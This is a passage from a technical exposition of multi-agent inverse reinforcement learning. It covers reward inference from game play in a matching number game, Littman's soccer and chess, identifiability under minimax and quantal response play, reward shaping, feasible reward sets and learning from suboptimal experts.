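This is a convex quadratic program with a single best solution, which standard software can find. When Σ is the identity matrix, that solution is the reward closest to the prior mean among those that fit.

Suppose an observer of the number game guesses that Row gets 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The table closest to this guess that fits the play has about 1.18 for a match on 1, 0.64 for a match on 2 and 0.09 for each mismatch. Fitting the table to the play corrects the guess that both matches are worth the same. A second observer sees the same play but starts from the opposite guess, 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. This observer's table has −0.18 for a match on 1, 0.36 for a match on 2 and 0.91 for each mismatch, which leads to the conclusion that Row is trying to avoid Column. A third observer, with a prior mean of zero,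 infers zero for every entry.

### Soccer on twenty squares

The main experiment used a richer version of Littman's soccer game. Players A and B move at the same time on a 4 × 5 grid, each going one square in any of four directions or standing still. A scores by carrying the ball into either of two squares on the left edge, and B scores the same way on the right. The player with the ball can also shoot from any square, and the probability of scoring depends only on that square. If the players land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability β, which was 0.6 in the observed games. After a goal or a missed shot, both players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random. The players' positions and possession of the ball give 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 states, and the discount factor was 0.9.

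The researchers used Shapley's iteration to compute a minimax pair of policies and gave the observer both policies in full. The observer had to work out where the goals were and how likely each player was to score from each square. The expected reward for a shot equals its probability of success, so inferring the rewards also reveals each player's shooting skill.

The experiments used six priors, combining three means with two covariance matrices. The weak mean gave A 0.8 points whenever A had the ball and −0.8 whenever B had it. The median mean gave A a point for having the ball anywhere on the left edge and half a point for any shot, with the reverse for B. The strong mean was the same except that it put the goals in the correct squares.

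The weak covariance matrix was the identity, which treats every reward as a separate unknown. The strong one, called "structured" below, encoded the beliefs that a shot's value depends only on the shooter's square and that all other actions in a given state earn the same reward.

For each prior, the table gives the root-mean-square error in the 40 shot probabilities and the results of a playing test. In this test, a third player, C, learns the rewards by watching A and B, then takes A's place against B with a different value of β. C plays a minimax policy for the inferred rewards, and B plays one for the true rewards. Each setting had 10,000 rounds, and the percentages are C's wins as a share of the games that had a winner.

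| Prior mean | Covariance | Error in shot probabilities | C's wins, β = 0.4 | C's wins, β = 1 | C's wins, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Identity | 0.4535 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | Identity | 0.2169 | 37.6% | 39.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong | Identity | 0.2058 | 37.6% | 37.3% | 49.3% |
| Weak | Structured | 0.0671 | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Median | Structured | 0.0387 | 49.7% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
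| Strong | Structured | 0.0259 | 49.2% | 49.8% | 49.8% |

For comparison, a C who knew the true rewards won between 49.4% and 50.1%, and a C who moved at random won between 19.2% and 22.9%.

The true probabilities range from 1 in the goal squares to 0 in the corners farthest from them. Guessing 0.8 for every square, as the weak mean does, gives an error of about 0.49, and guessing 0.5 gives about 0.31. With the identity covariance, watching two perfect players reduced the error only from 0.49 to 0.45 with the weak mean, and from 0.31 to a little over 0.2 with the other two means. The weak mean's error after watching the games was therefore still higher than the error from guessing 0.5 everywhere without watching them.

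### Why the covariance mattered more than the mean

Replacing the weak mean with the strong one, with the identity covariance, halved the error. Keeping the weak mean and adding the structure cut the error to about a seventh. The number of unknowns explains most of this.

In each of the 800 states, the player with the ball has six actions and the other has five, so there are 800 × 6 × 5 = 24,000 rewards to infer. The minimax conditions give one inequality per action of each player in each state, or 800 × 11 = 8,800 in total. The rewards can therefore change in at least 24,000 − 8,800 = 15,200 independent directions without affecting any inequality. With an identity prior covariance, the inferred rewards stay at the prior mean along those directions, whether or not that mean is correct.

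A's shot from a given square appears 100 times in the full list of rewards, once for each combination of B's position and action, and the structured covariance makes all 100 entries nearly equal. That leaves at most 40 shot values and 800 values for the other actions, so the same 8,800 inequalities constrain at most 840 unknowns instead of 24,000. Evidence about a shot in one situation also corrects its value in all the others, whereas a better mean improves only the starting point and doesn't spread corrections between states.

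The assumed structure was also exactly correct, because the researchers built the game that way. None of the six priors included a false belief about which rewards go together. In real soccer, a nearby defender makes a shot harder. An observer who assumed otherwise would spread errors across the field as efficiently as this one spread corrections. The experiment shows the value of correct structural knowledge, but it doesn't test how well the method works when that knowledge is wrong.

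The 0% in the first row is surprising because even random moves won about a fifth of the decided games. Under the weak mean, holding the ball forever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 points. Scoring adds nothing to this and risks handing the ball to the opponent. The quadratic program shifts the rewards away from the weak mean only as far as the inequalities require, so the observed moves may end up barely as good as keeping the ball. When β changes, C has to compute a new policy, which may well be never to score. The researchers report the sudden collapse but don't trace it to particular moves, so this is only a likely cause.

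The results near 50% are weaker evidence of good play than they seem. Chance alone moves a percentage by about half a point over 10,000 decided games, so the results for the three structured priors are indistinguishable from those for the true rewards. But B was playing a minimax policy, which guarantees B's own value without exploiting the opponent's mistakes. In the number game, a Column who always picks 1 does as well against Row's equilibrium mixture as a perfect Column does. C might likewise break even with B and still lose heavily to an opponent trained to exploit C.

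How much the observer can learn also depends on what the players had reason to do. The researchers repeated the inference with the best prior while varying β in the observed games, and the recovered shot probabilities became less accurate as β fell. When β is low, players rarely lose the ball in collisions, so dribbling is safer than shooting. At β = 0.2, a player who faced four collisions on the way to goal would keep the ball with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so nobody shoots from a square where the chance of scoring is 0.3 or 0.1. The observer learns only that such shots aren't worth taking, which gives an upper bound on their value but doesn't show how far below it the value lies.

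### One agent or two?

Since the observer knows B's policy, it could also treat B as part of the environment, as in the one-agent reduction. In *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) asked whether ordinary IRL would then do as well as a two-agent method. They reasoned that if it did, there would be no point in developing a two-agent method.

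The one-agent method is also a quadratic program with a Gaussian prior. It infers r̄(s, a), the reward averaged over B's actions, and requires that A can't gain by switching to any single action.

They compared the methods first on a game without shooting, using the weak mean and the identity covariance, and then on the full game, using all three means and a structured covariance. In both games, the two-agent rewards were much closer to the true rewards than the one-agent rewards were. The one-agent method failed to give a reasonable estimate of A's shot probabilities with any of the three means.

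To test the rewards in play, Lin and colleagues had player A follow a minimax policy for the one-agent rewards and player B follow one for the two-agent rewards. The game treats both sides equally, so equally good rewards would have given each player about half the wins. They simulated 5,000 rounds per setting and again counted only decided games.

| Prior mean (structured covariance) | B's wins, β = 0 | B's wins, β = 0.6 | B's wins, β = 1 |
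|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Median | 77.1% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Strong | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The player using the two-agent rewards won in every setting, including β = 0.6, where the rules were the same as in the observed games. Oddly, the one-agent player lost every decided game with the strong mean, which contains everything in the median mean plus the correct goal squares. Lin and colleagues don't explain this. As with the 0% in the other study, a total loss seems more likely to come from rewards that gave the player no incentive to score than from slightly inaccurate ones.

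They suggest several possible reasons for the overall difference: IRL assumes that the other agents are passive, it handles mixed strategies poorly, and it can't fully capture the information in an equilibrium. The first reason is doubtful here because B's policy was fixed and known, which made the reduction to a one-agent problem exact.

The inequalities suggest a more concrete reason. A's conditions depend on the reward only through its average over B's actions, so they are the same conditions the one-agent method uses. The two-agent method adds B's conditions. In the number game, the observer learns from the one-agent method only that Row's two picks are equally good on average. Column's indifference gives the second equation, which the observer needs to work out that the two mismatches have the same reward.

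On this reading, the two-agent method does better because it uses twice as many policies as evidence and assumes that B wants the exact opposite of what A wants. If that assumption were false, the observer would draw wrong conclusions about A from B's half of the inequalities. The soccer game was designed to be zero-sum, so the comparison shows the benefit of the assumption but not its risk.

The one-agent rewards were also at a disadvantage in the test. A had to compute a minimax policy, which requires knowing how much A would lose from each of B's actions. For each of A's actions, the one-agent method had averaged B's shots into a single figure, weighted by how often B took them in the observed games. A therefore couldn't distinguish a position where B shoots often but badly from one where B shoots rarely but well.

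### The cost of needing complete policies

These are early results on a small board, and the method doesn't extend easily to larger ones. The soccer program has 24,000 unknowns and 8,800 inequalities, so its constraints already have about 211 million coefficients, although many may be zero. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes methods based on tables and on linear or quadratic programming as unsuitable for large games with unknown dynamics. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists the general-sum successor by Lin, Adams and Beling among the methods that don't use function approximation, which means using a formula or network to generalise across states.

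The method also has a more basic difficulty that more computing power would not solve. It needs the exact probabilities of both players' actions as input, but game records contain only the actions. Lin, Beling and Cogill raised this problem themselves. A single observation in a state shows what a deterministic policy does there, but no finite number of observations gives the exact probabilities used by a player who randomises.

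Small errors in the observed mixture can badly distort the inferred reward. Suppose that in 30 rounds of the number game, Row picks 1 twelve times and Column picks 1 nine times, which is normal variation if each picks 1 a third of the time. Suppose also that the observer knows the two mismatches pay the same, and measures the value of each match relative to a mismatch. Column is indifferent, given Row's frequencies, only if a match on 1 is worth 1.5 times as much as a match on 2. Row is indifferent, given Column's frequencies, only if it is worth about 2.3 times as much. Both conditions hold only if each match is worth the same as a mismatch, so the only table that fits pays the same for every outcome.

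The kind of structural knowledge that made the soccer experiment work can leave no possible solution when the policies are only estimates, because the all-or-nothing likelihood rules out any reward that doesn't fit them exactly. Lin, Beling and Cogill concluded that in games an observer should treat the strategies as hidden quantities that connect the rewards to the recorded actions, and estimate them too.

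Chess players who never randomise would avoid this difficulty, but the matrices B and G still have a row for every state, including positions that no recorded game reached.

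## How much of the reward can recorded play reveal?

It can be hard to infer rewards from players who never make mistakes. In the number game, exact minimax policies determined the payments only up to an added constant and a multiplier. Because the multiplier could be zero or negative, it was impossible to tell even whether Row wanted a match.

A minimax player who mixes two actions is indifferent between them and stays indifferent if all the payments are multiplied by the same number, so how often it picks each action doesn't reveal the size of the payments. A softmax player usually prefers one action, and how much more often it picks that action depends on how much better the action is, so its frequencies also carry information about the size of the payments.

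### Two noisy players

Suppose Row and Column both follow softmax policies with β = 1, and each computes its Q-values against the policy that the other actually follows. Such a pair of policies is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). If Row picks 1 with probability p and Column picks 1 with probability q, the softmax formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2q − (1 − q)

ln(q / (1 − q)) = (1 − p) − 2p

In each equation, the left-hand side is a player's log-odds of picking 1, and the right-hand side is the amount by which picking 1 beats picking 2 for that player. The only solution is p ≈ 0.522 and q ≈ 0.362.

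Now suppose an observer knows p, q and β, and also knows that mismatches pay nothing. Write a for the payment for a match on 1 and b for a match on 2. The same two equations become

0.362a − 0.638b = 0.087

0.522a − 0.478b = 0.565

Apart from rounding, the only solution is a = 2 and b = 1. The observer has recovered the table, including Row's preference for matching. Minimax play would have given only a = 2b, so noisy play can reveal more than perfect play.

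The two equations have a single solution unless p = q. At the minimax policies, p and q are both 1/3, so the two equations are the same. This also happens with noisy players if the two matches give the same reward. Each player then picks 1 with probability 1/2, whatever that reward is, and the observer learns only that a = b.

When p and q are close but not equal, the solution exists but is sensitive to small errors in the frequencies. With 1,000 recorded rounds of this game, the estimate of a would typically be off by about 0.4, and reducing that error to 0.1 takes about 16,000 rounds. The observer also needs to know β, because they can't separate it from the size of the payments using play alone. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) avoids this requirement by fixing the overall size of the weights and estimating β along with them.

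Knowing that mismatches pay nothing turns out to be essential. Without it, the observer has two equations for four unknown payments, and this table leads to exactly the same play as the true one:

| | Column picks 1 | Column picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks 1 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Row picks 2 | 2.18 | −0.24 |

In this table, Row does better by avoiding a match, whichever number Column picks. So noise lets the observer infer the scale of the payments, but the observer still can't tell from the frequencies alone who is trying to match.

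### Counting equations

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, worked out when the answer is unique in any zero-sum game between softmax players. Suppose the agent has m actions and the opponent has n. Comparing each action with the player's first action gives

ln(π₁(a) / π₁(1)) = β × the sum over o of π₂(o) × [Q(a, o) − Q(1, o)], for a = 2, …, m

ln(π₂(o) / π₂(1)) = −β × the sum over a of π₁(a) × [Q(a, o) − Q(a, 1)], for o = 2, …, n

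These equations are linear in Q once the observer knows the policies, even though softmax policies depend on the payoffs in a complicated way. There are m + n − 2 equations for the mn unknown entries of the payoff table, so the gap widens quickly as games get larger. A two-by-two game has 2 equations for 4 unknowns, and a single state of the soccer game, with six actions for one player and five for the other, would have 9 equations for 30 unknowns.

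To close the gap, Liao and colleagues assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, Q(a, o) = φ(a, o) · θ, so only the d weights in θ are unknown. Substituting this into the equations gives a matrix with m + n − 2 rows and d columns. The weights are unique if and only if this matrix has rank d, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. This rank condition requires d ≤ m + n − 2, but that isn't sufficient, because some equations may follow from the others. The number game with zero payments for mismatches has one feature for each kind of match, and the rank condition is p ≠ q.

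An observer who has recorded actions instead of exact policies can estimate the policies from action frequencies, put the estimates into the equations and find the weights by least squares. For N independent rounds, the squared error in the whole payoff table shrinks in proportion to 1/N, with a factor that grows like m² + n². If the rank condition fails, the method returns a set containing all weights that nearly satisfy the equations and aren't too large. An observer who needs a single answer can take the smallest weights that fit, but this choice, like the mean-zero prior in the Bayesian method, isn't based on what the players want.

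In an extended version of the paper, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on simulated one-shot games, with 1,000 to 1,000,000 rounds and 100 repetitions at each size. The first game had four actions for one player, six for the other and two weights. It met the rank condition, so the weights were unique, and the errors in the weights and the payoff table fell at roughly the expected rate of 1/√N. The second game had six actions for each player and six weights. The weights weren't unique, even with ten equations for six unknowns, and the estimated payoffs didn't converge to the true ones. The QRE computed from those payoffs still kept getting closer to the players' true policies, so checking only how well the inferred payoffs predicted play would not have revealed the problem.

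### From Q-values back to rewards

In a game with several states, the equations apply to the Q-values in each state, and these include future rewards. Liao and colleagues treat games with a fixed number of steps H, in which both players act at once in every state. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, doing the following at each one:

1. Estimate both players' policies from how often they chose each action in each state.
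2. Solve the linear equations for the weights of Q, pooling the equations from all states.
3. Compute the value V of each state from Q and the policies, and estimate from the recorded transitions what value to expect after each pair of actions.
4. Subtract γ times the expected next value from Q. What remains is the reward.

The value in the third step includes a term for randomness. A softmax policy is the best policy for a player who receives a bonus equal to 1/β times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. V(s) is therefore the average of the Q-values plus the agent's bonus minus the opponent's.

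Because many rewards may fit, Liao and colleagues measure error as the Hausdorff distance between the set of rewards that truly fit and the set that the algorithm returns. This distance is small only if every reward in either set has a close neighbour in the other. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of recorded games, so halving it takes four times as many games. The proof assumes that each state turns up often enough at each step, and that the features vary enough in the recorded play.

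They tested the algorithm on a game with four states, five actions for each player, six steps and two reward weights, with β = 0.5. The policy error in the table is the sum of the differences between the true policies and those computed from the inferred reward, so 0.0024 is about a quarter of a percentage point across both players. Each figure is an average over 100 repetitions.

| Recorded games | Error in the reward | Error in the policies |
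|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times as much data, an error proportional to 1/√T should fall to 32% of its original size. The policy error fell to 34%, but the reward error fell only to 59%. The reward error barely changed when the data doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 games.

A likely reason is that the reward wasn't fully identifiable. Liao and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities, like the rewards, are weighted sums of the features. The probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1, so some combination of the features must equal 1 for every state and every pair of actions. Adding a multiple of this combination to Q shifts all the Q-values by the same amount and leaves every policy unchanged. The matrix can therefore have rank d − 1 at most, so the rank condition can't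 hold under their assumption. At best, the observer learns the reward up to an added constant at each step. This constant doesn't affect play, but it would keep the measured reward error from going to zero.

### Rewards that lead to the same play

Added constants are a special case of a larger ambiguity, which affects perfect and noisy players alike. Choose any function Φ(s) of the state, called a potential. Whenever the game moves from s to s′, add this bonus to the agent's reward:

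γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole game, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, so the total is −Φ(s₀), which neither player can influence. If the game ends, this requires the potential to be zero in every final state.

Adding such bonuses is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it for one agent in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the result to games with any number of players, each with its own potential. Shaping lowers a player's value and all of that player's Q-values in state s by Φ(s), so every Nash equilibrium stays an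 equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, also proved that the equilibria don't change. Lu and colleagues added the converse that for any other bonus that depends only on s and s′, there is a game whose equilibria it can change.

In chess, Φ could be the material balance, with a queen worth nine points. Take γ = 1, and suppose White's original reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. After shaping, winning a queen gives White nine points at once, but White has to give back whatever lead remains when the game ends. A player with the shaped reward may seem greedy for material, but the optimal moves in every position are the same under both rewards, so no number of recorded games could be used to determine which reward a player has.

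*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) points out that this ambiguity is not a problem if all the rewards that fit the recorded play lead to the same outcome in the intended use. But for someone who wants to explain a player's motives, the greedy player and the result-minded player are very different.

Shaping explains only part of the ambiguity in the number game. The repeated game has one state, so shaping can only add a constant to every payment. It can't turn the true table into the one in which Row wants to avoid a match. That second table also fits the recorded play because Row's frequencies depend only on payments averaged over Column's choices, and Column's only on payments averaged over Row's. Changes that cancel out in both averages don't affect either player's frequencies.

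This problem disappears when the players take turns, because only one of them acts in each state. Suppose an observer knows the complete softmax policies in a zero-sum turn-based game, the transition probabilities and β. The observer can assign any value V(s) to each state and set

Q(s, a) = V(s) + ln π(a | s) / β

in the agent's states, with a minus sign before the logarithm in the opponent's. Subtracting γ times the expected next value gives a reward that fits the play exactly. Different choices of V give rewards that differ only by shaping. In chess, even perfect knowledge of two softmax players would therefore leave one free number for every position.

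The rank condition can still hold in such a game if the chosen features rule out shaping. If no combination of the features gives all the moves in each position the same score, the model can't represent a change in V(s) alone. The reward is then unique, but only because of how the observer set up the model.

### The same player against different opponents

Records of one player facing several opponents can remove ambiguity that no amount of data about one pairing would. Suppose the observer of the number game also sees Row play a second Column, who picks 1 half the time. If Row again follows a softmax policy with β = 1, it picks 1 about 62% of the time, and its log-odds are 0.5. Write x for what Row gains by picking 1 instead of 2 when Column picks 1, and y for the same gain when Column picks 2. The two pairings give

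0.362x + 0.638y = 0.087

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

so x = 2 and y = −1. Row wants to match after all. Under the misleading table above, Row would have picked 1 only 40% of the time against the second Column. Adding the equation for the first Column's choices gives all four payments up to a constant, and the observer no longer has to know anything about mismatches in advance.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, proved a result of this kind for games with many states. In their model, a selfish player's reward depends on the state and its own action. A QRE in one group of players determines this reward only up to shaping. Adding a QRE from a second group, with sufficiently different partners, determines it up to a single constant. Partners affect which state comes next, so the same shaping bonus, averaged over the partners' behaviour,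 depends differently on the player's action in each group. A false reward that explains the play in one group therefore generally fails in the other. The exact requirement is another rank condition, on a matrix built from the transition probabilities in both groups.

Chess databases are promising because they contain many games by the same player against different opponents, but the theorem assumes that the player responds to each opponent's actual policy. A grandmaster who plays the same way against everyone supplies only one set of frequencies. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that a record of one fixed pair of policies, however long, may not reveal enough even to choose a good policy. It then develops a method for finding informative opponent policies when the observer can choose how the opponent plays.

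### Reporting every reward that fits

An observer can report the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that would make the observed behaviour rational in the assumed sense, instead of picking one reward. Anyone who later learns more about the players can then rule out some of these rewards without repeating the inference.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this set for Markov games. Suppose first that the players follow a deterministic Nash equilibrium. As long as the opponent sticks to it, a player's reward must have the form

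r(s, a, o) = V(s) − γ × (the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′) − a penalty

The penalty is zero for the player's equilibrium action and can be any non-negative number for its other actions. The function V is also arbitrary, and the terms containing V are shaping with Φ = −V. If each player has a separate reward, the record doesn't limit what a player gets when the opponent deviates.

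Freihaut and Ramponi use the example of the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and hunting stag is worthwhile only if both do it. In the original game, both hunting hare is a second equilibrium. Someone who sees both always hunt stag learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. One reward that fits this observation gives each hunter −1 when both hunt hare. Under that reward, stag is always the better choice, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that observing one equilibrium can reveal very little about the game, and they suggest requiring a reward to fit all the equilibria of the original game. That would help, but an observer normally has a record of only one equilibrium and cannot find the others without already knowing the reward.

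In a QRE, every action has a positive probability. An observer who knows the policies and transition probabilities can work out only r̄(s, a), the averaged reward from the one-agent reduction, and only up to the choice of V. Assuming a zero-sum game adds the opponent's equations but still doesn't determine the individual rewards.

Recorded play determines the rewards, up to an additive constant in each state and the choice of V, if the reward is separable, meaning that it is the sum of one term that depends on the agent's action and another that depends on the opponent's. This assumption needs independent support. In the number game, a separable table with 0.65 and 0.09 in the first row and 0.57 and 0 in the second reproduces the noisy players' frequencies, apart from rounding. In this table, Row slightly prefers 1 whatever Column does, so an observer who assumed separability would get a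 nearly unique answer but fail to see that the game is about matching.

Freihaut and Ramponi also give an upper bound on the number of samples needed in the QRE case. It grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the lowest probability of any action. If the rarest action has a probability of 1%, this factor is 100 million. The samples must also be spread evenly over all states and pairs of actions, which requires a simulator that can start the game from any state, and not just a database of finished games. Because this is only an upper bound, far fewer samples may be enough.

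In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) found upper and lower bounds for one-shot games in which each player has n actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Their observer sees independent samples of both players' actions and must estimate the feasible set to within a Hausdorff distance of ε, with a failure probability of at most δ.

If the players follow an exact Nash equilibrium, no finite number of samples is enough to recover the set of feasible rewards in the worst case. Suppose Column always picks 1. If Row always picks 2, Row's payoff for 2 can exceed the payoff for 1 by any amount. But if Row picks 1 with probability one in a million, Row must be indifferent between the two actions, so their payoffs must be equal. The feasible sets in these two cases are far apart, yet a record of a thousand rounds will almost certainly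 look the same in both.

The problem becomes manageable if every action that a player uses has at least some minimum probability. The observer then needs enough samples to see which actions the players use, plus a number proportional to

(n + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

A simple procedure achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. The observer counts how often the players chose each action and returns all the payoff tables for which those frequencies are an exact equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues proved that no other method can do substantially better in the worst case.

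The minimum probability isn't necessary if the observer allows for approximate equilibria, in which neither player could gain more than α by deviating. But the number of samples is then proportional to (n + ln(1/δ)) / (αε²). With two actions, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, this formula gives about 50,000 samples, compared with about 500 from the earlier one, ignoring constant factors in both. The formula divides by α because the feasible set depends heavily on actions with probabilities close to α, which are hard to estimate.

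These results help explain what happened in the 30 rounds of the number game, where Row played 1 twelve times and Column played it nine times. When the observer required both mismatches to pay the same, only a table with four equal payments fitted those counts. Without that restriction, a table with 2 and 0 in the first row and −1/3 and 1 in the second fits them exactly and is close to the true table. Small errors in the frequencies can therefore eliminate every informative reward of a particular form without moving the whole feasible set very far. Even a perfect estimate of the set would contain the zero table.

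### Positions that occur only once

The guarantee for Liao and colleagues' frequency-based algorithm requires every state to occur at every step with at least some probability C. Chess doesn't meet this condition, because the starting position can't recur once a pawn has moved. A weaker condition would cover only the positions that are possible at each step.

Even then, a chess database is far too small. The theorem requires at least ln(2HS/δ) / C² recorded games, where S is the number of states. The probabilities of all states at a given step add up to 1, so C can't be larger than 1/S. With games of 80 single moves, about the average on chessgames.com, and δ = 0.05, the 7 billion games from Lichess would be enough for at most about 20,000 states, and only if the states were all equally common. In chess, more than 70,000 positions are possible after two moves by each player.

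The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so the algorithm might still work with less data. But its first step fails on a position that occurs only once, as most middlegame positions in a database do. The estimated policy gives the recorded move a probability of 1 and every other move 0, so the log-odds are infinite. Replacing the zeros with a small number makes the calculation possible, but the answer then depends on that number, and the record gives no basis for choosing it. With β = 1, replacing zero with 0.01 makes the recorded move about 4.6 points better than an alternative, while 0.001 makes it about 6.9 points better.

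Recorded games cover only the opening extremely well. They give very accurate frequencies for the common first moves, but those frequencies combine the choices of many different players.

The extended version of the algorithm handles rare states by sharing information between states. It estimates each player's policy with a regression on moves, like the one in Tossou and Dimitrakakis's policy-optimality model, so a position that occurs only once still helps estimate weights that apply to every position. Liao and colleagues no longer need a minimum probability for every state, but they guarantee only that the average error is small, and this average gives common states more weight than rare ones. The error bound still grows with the square root of the number of states, which makes it too loose to be useful for chess.

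In a middlegame position that never recurs, the inferred reward therefore comes almost entirely from the features. If they include material and king safety but not pawn structure, the regression can only attribute a move made to improve the pawns to material and king safety, and more games won't correct this.

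## What if the recorded players make mistakes?

A chess player who leaves a queen where the opponent can take it may want to lose, may have misjudged the position, or may have picked up the wrong piece. The record shows the same move in all three cases. Many human errors follow a pattern, but softmax models treat every bad move as a random slip, with worse mistakes being less likely. If a player overrates attacks and keeps making unsound sacrifices, an observer who allows only for random slips will conclude that the player wants to lose pieces.

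### Separating what players want from how they pursue it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without knowing anything about an agent's errors. They describe the agent by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A perfect planner returns the optimal policy, and a human planner returns a worse one. The observer knows the policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

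Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner could ignore the reward and always return π. So even perfect knowledge of behaviour rules out no reward. Whatever someone does on the agent's behalf, their shortfall is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the behaviour.

A common remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any:

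- The player wants nothing and plays this way regardless.
- The player gets a reward of 1 for each move it actually makes and 0 for any other, and never looks beyond the current move.
- The player gets −1 for each move it actually makes and 0 for any other, and always picks the worst move.

Running the planner on the reward produces π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines to that program. For a chess program that looks three moves ahead and maximises material, the true pair may be just as short as the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, citing psychological evidence, that the true pair is longer for humans because it has to specify each bias and its strength.

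Simplicity also doesn't help us distinguish a reward from its opposite. A player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as a player who wants to lose but is just as bad at it. In the number game, if we reverse the signs of β and every payment, Row's frequencies stay the same against every possible Column. We needed the assumption that β was positive to conclude from the records of a second Column that Row wanted to match.

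Choosing between these explanations requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what players are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational play. One example is the assumption that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions, because they often agree about each other's motives and mistakes.

A hand of poker illustrates the problem. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. The cards alone make that unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he seems so confident. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Game records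 don't contain that reasoning, so methods that learn from them have to assume something about the players' errors.

### Choosing the reward that makes the mistakes small

Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, assume only that the experts play reasonably well. They point out that hardly anyone believes Go players have found an equilibrium. Their method looks for the reward under which the experts' play comes closest to an equilibrium.

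Write f for the first player's policy, g for the second player's, and v(f, g; s) for the first player's expected discounted reward from state s. For a candidate reward R, let f\* and g\* be equilibrium policies, and let f_E and g_E be the experts' policies. The method minimises over R

the average over s of [v(f\*, g_E; s) − v(f_E, g\*; s)]

The first term is at least the value of the game, because f\* guarantees that much against anyone. The second is at most the value, because g\* prevents f_E from getting more. The difference is the total that the two experts lose against equilibrium opponents.

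The records don't show what an expert would do in unrecorded states, so Wang and Klabjan use the expert's choice only for the first action and the equilibrium policies after that. In chess, the objective would measure how much value each recorded move loses if both sides play perfectly afterwards.

Neural networks represent the reward and the two equilibrium policies. The algorithm alternates between two kinds of step:

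1. In the policy step, it trains f and g towards an equilibrium for the current reward.
2. In the reward step, it draws recorded positions and simulates 50 further steps from each in two ways: once with the second expert's recorded action against f\*, and once with the first expert's against g\*. It then adjusts the reward to shrink the difference between the two totals.

The policy step runs at every iteration. The reward step runs at most once per 1,000 iterations, with 20 updates each time, and only if specially trained opponents can gain little against the current policies. A reward of zero everywhere would make the difference zero, so the algorithm also needs a regulariser, an extra term that penalises unwanted rewards.

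To find f\*, Wang and Klabjan use 90 of every 100 iterations to train an opponent to beat the current f and the other 10 to improve f against that opponent. They find g\* separately in the same way. They prove that if no small change to f improves its worst-case value, that value is already the best possible. f then can't do better against some mixture of the opponent's best responses, so f and that mixture form an equilibrium. The proof applies to policies stored as tables, with a separate probability for every action in every state, but not to neural networks.

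The test was a chasing game on a 5 × 5 grid, with two predators against two prey. It has 390,625 states, compared with 800 in the soccer game. At each step, the predators lose points equal to the distance between the more isolated prey and its nearest predator, so they do badly if both chase the same prey. Wang and Klabjan computed near-equilibrium policies for this reward and then added mistakes. Each animal had a 5%, 10% or 20% chance of turning its intended move by 90 degrees or, if it had intended to stay put, moving at random. At 20%, all four animals moved as intended only 41% of the time. Each data set had 32,000 sequences of ten steps.

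The inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.65 to 0.68 across all three slip rates. The two rival methods, the Bayesian method from the soccer experiments and an older decentralised method, both assume optimal experts, and none of their correlations exceeded 0.31 in size. The table shows how far the learned policies fell short of the equilibrium value when they played equilibrium opponents, listing predators first and prey second.

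| Chance of a slip | Wang and Klabjan | Bayesian method | Decentralised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.8% / 4.4% | 24.1% / 33.5% | 197.0% / 38.9% |
| 10% | 10.3% / 6.9% | 44.3% / 33.5% | 100.0% / 41.9% |
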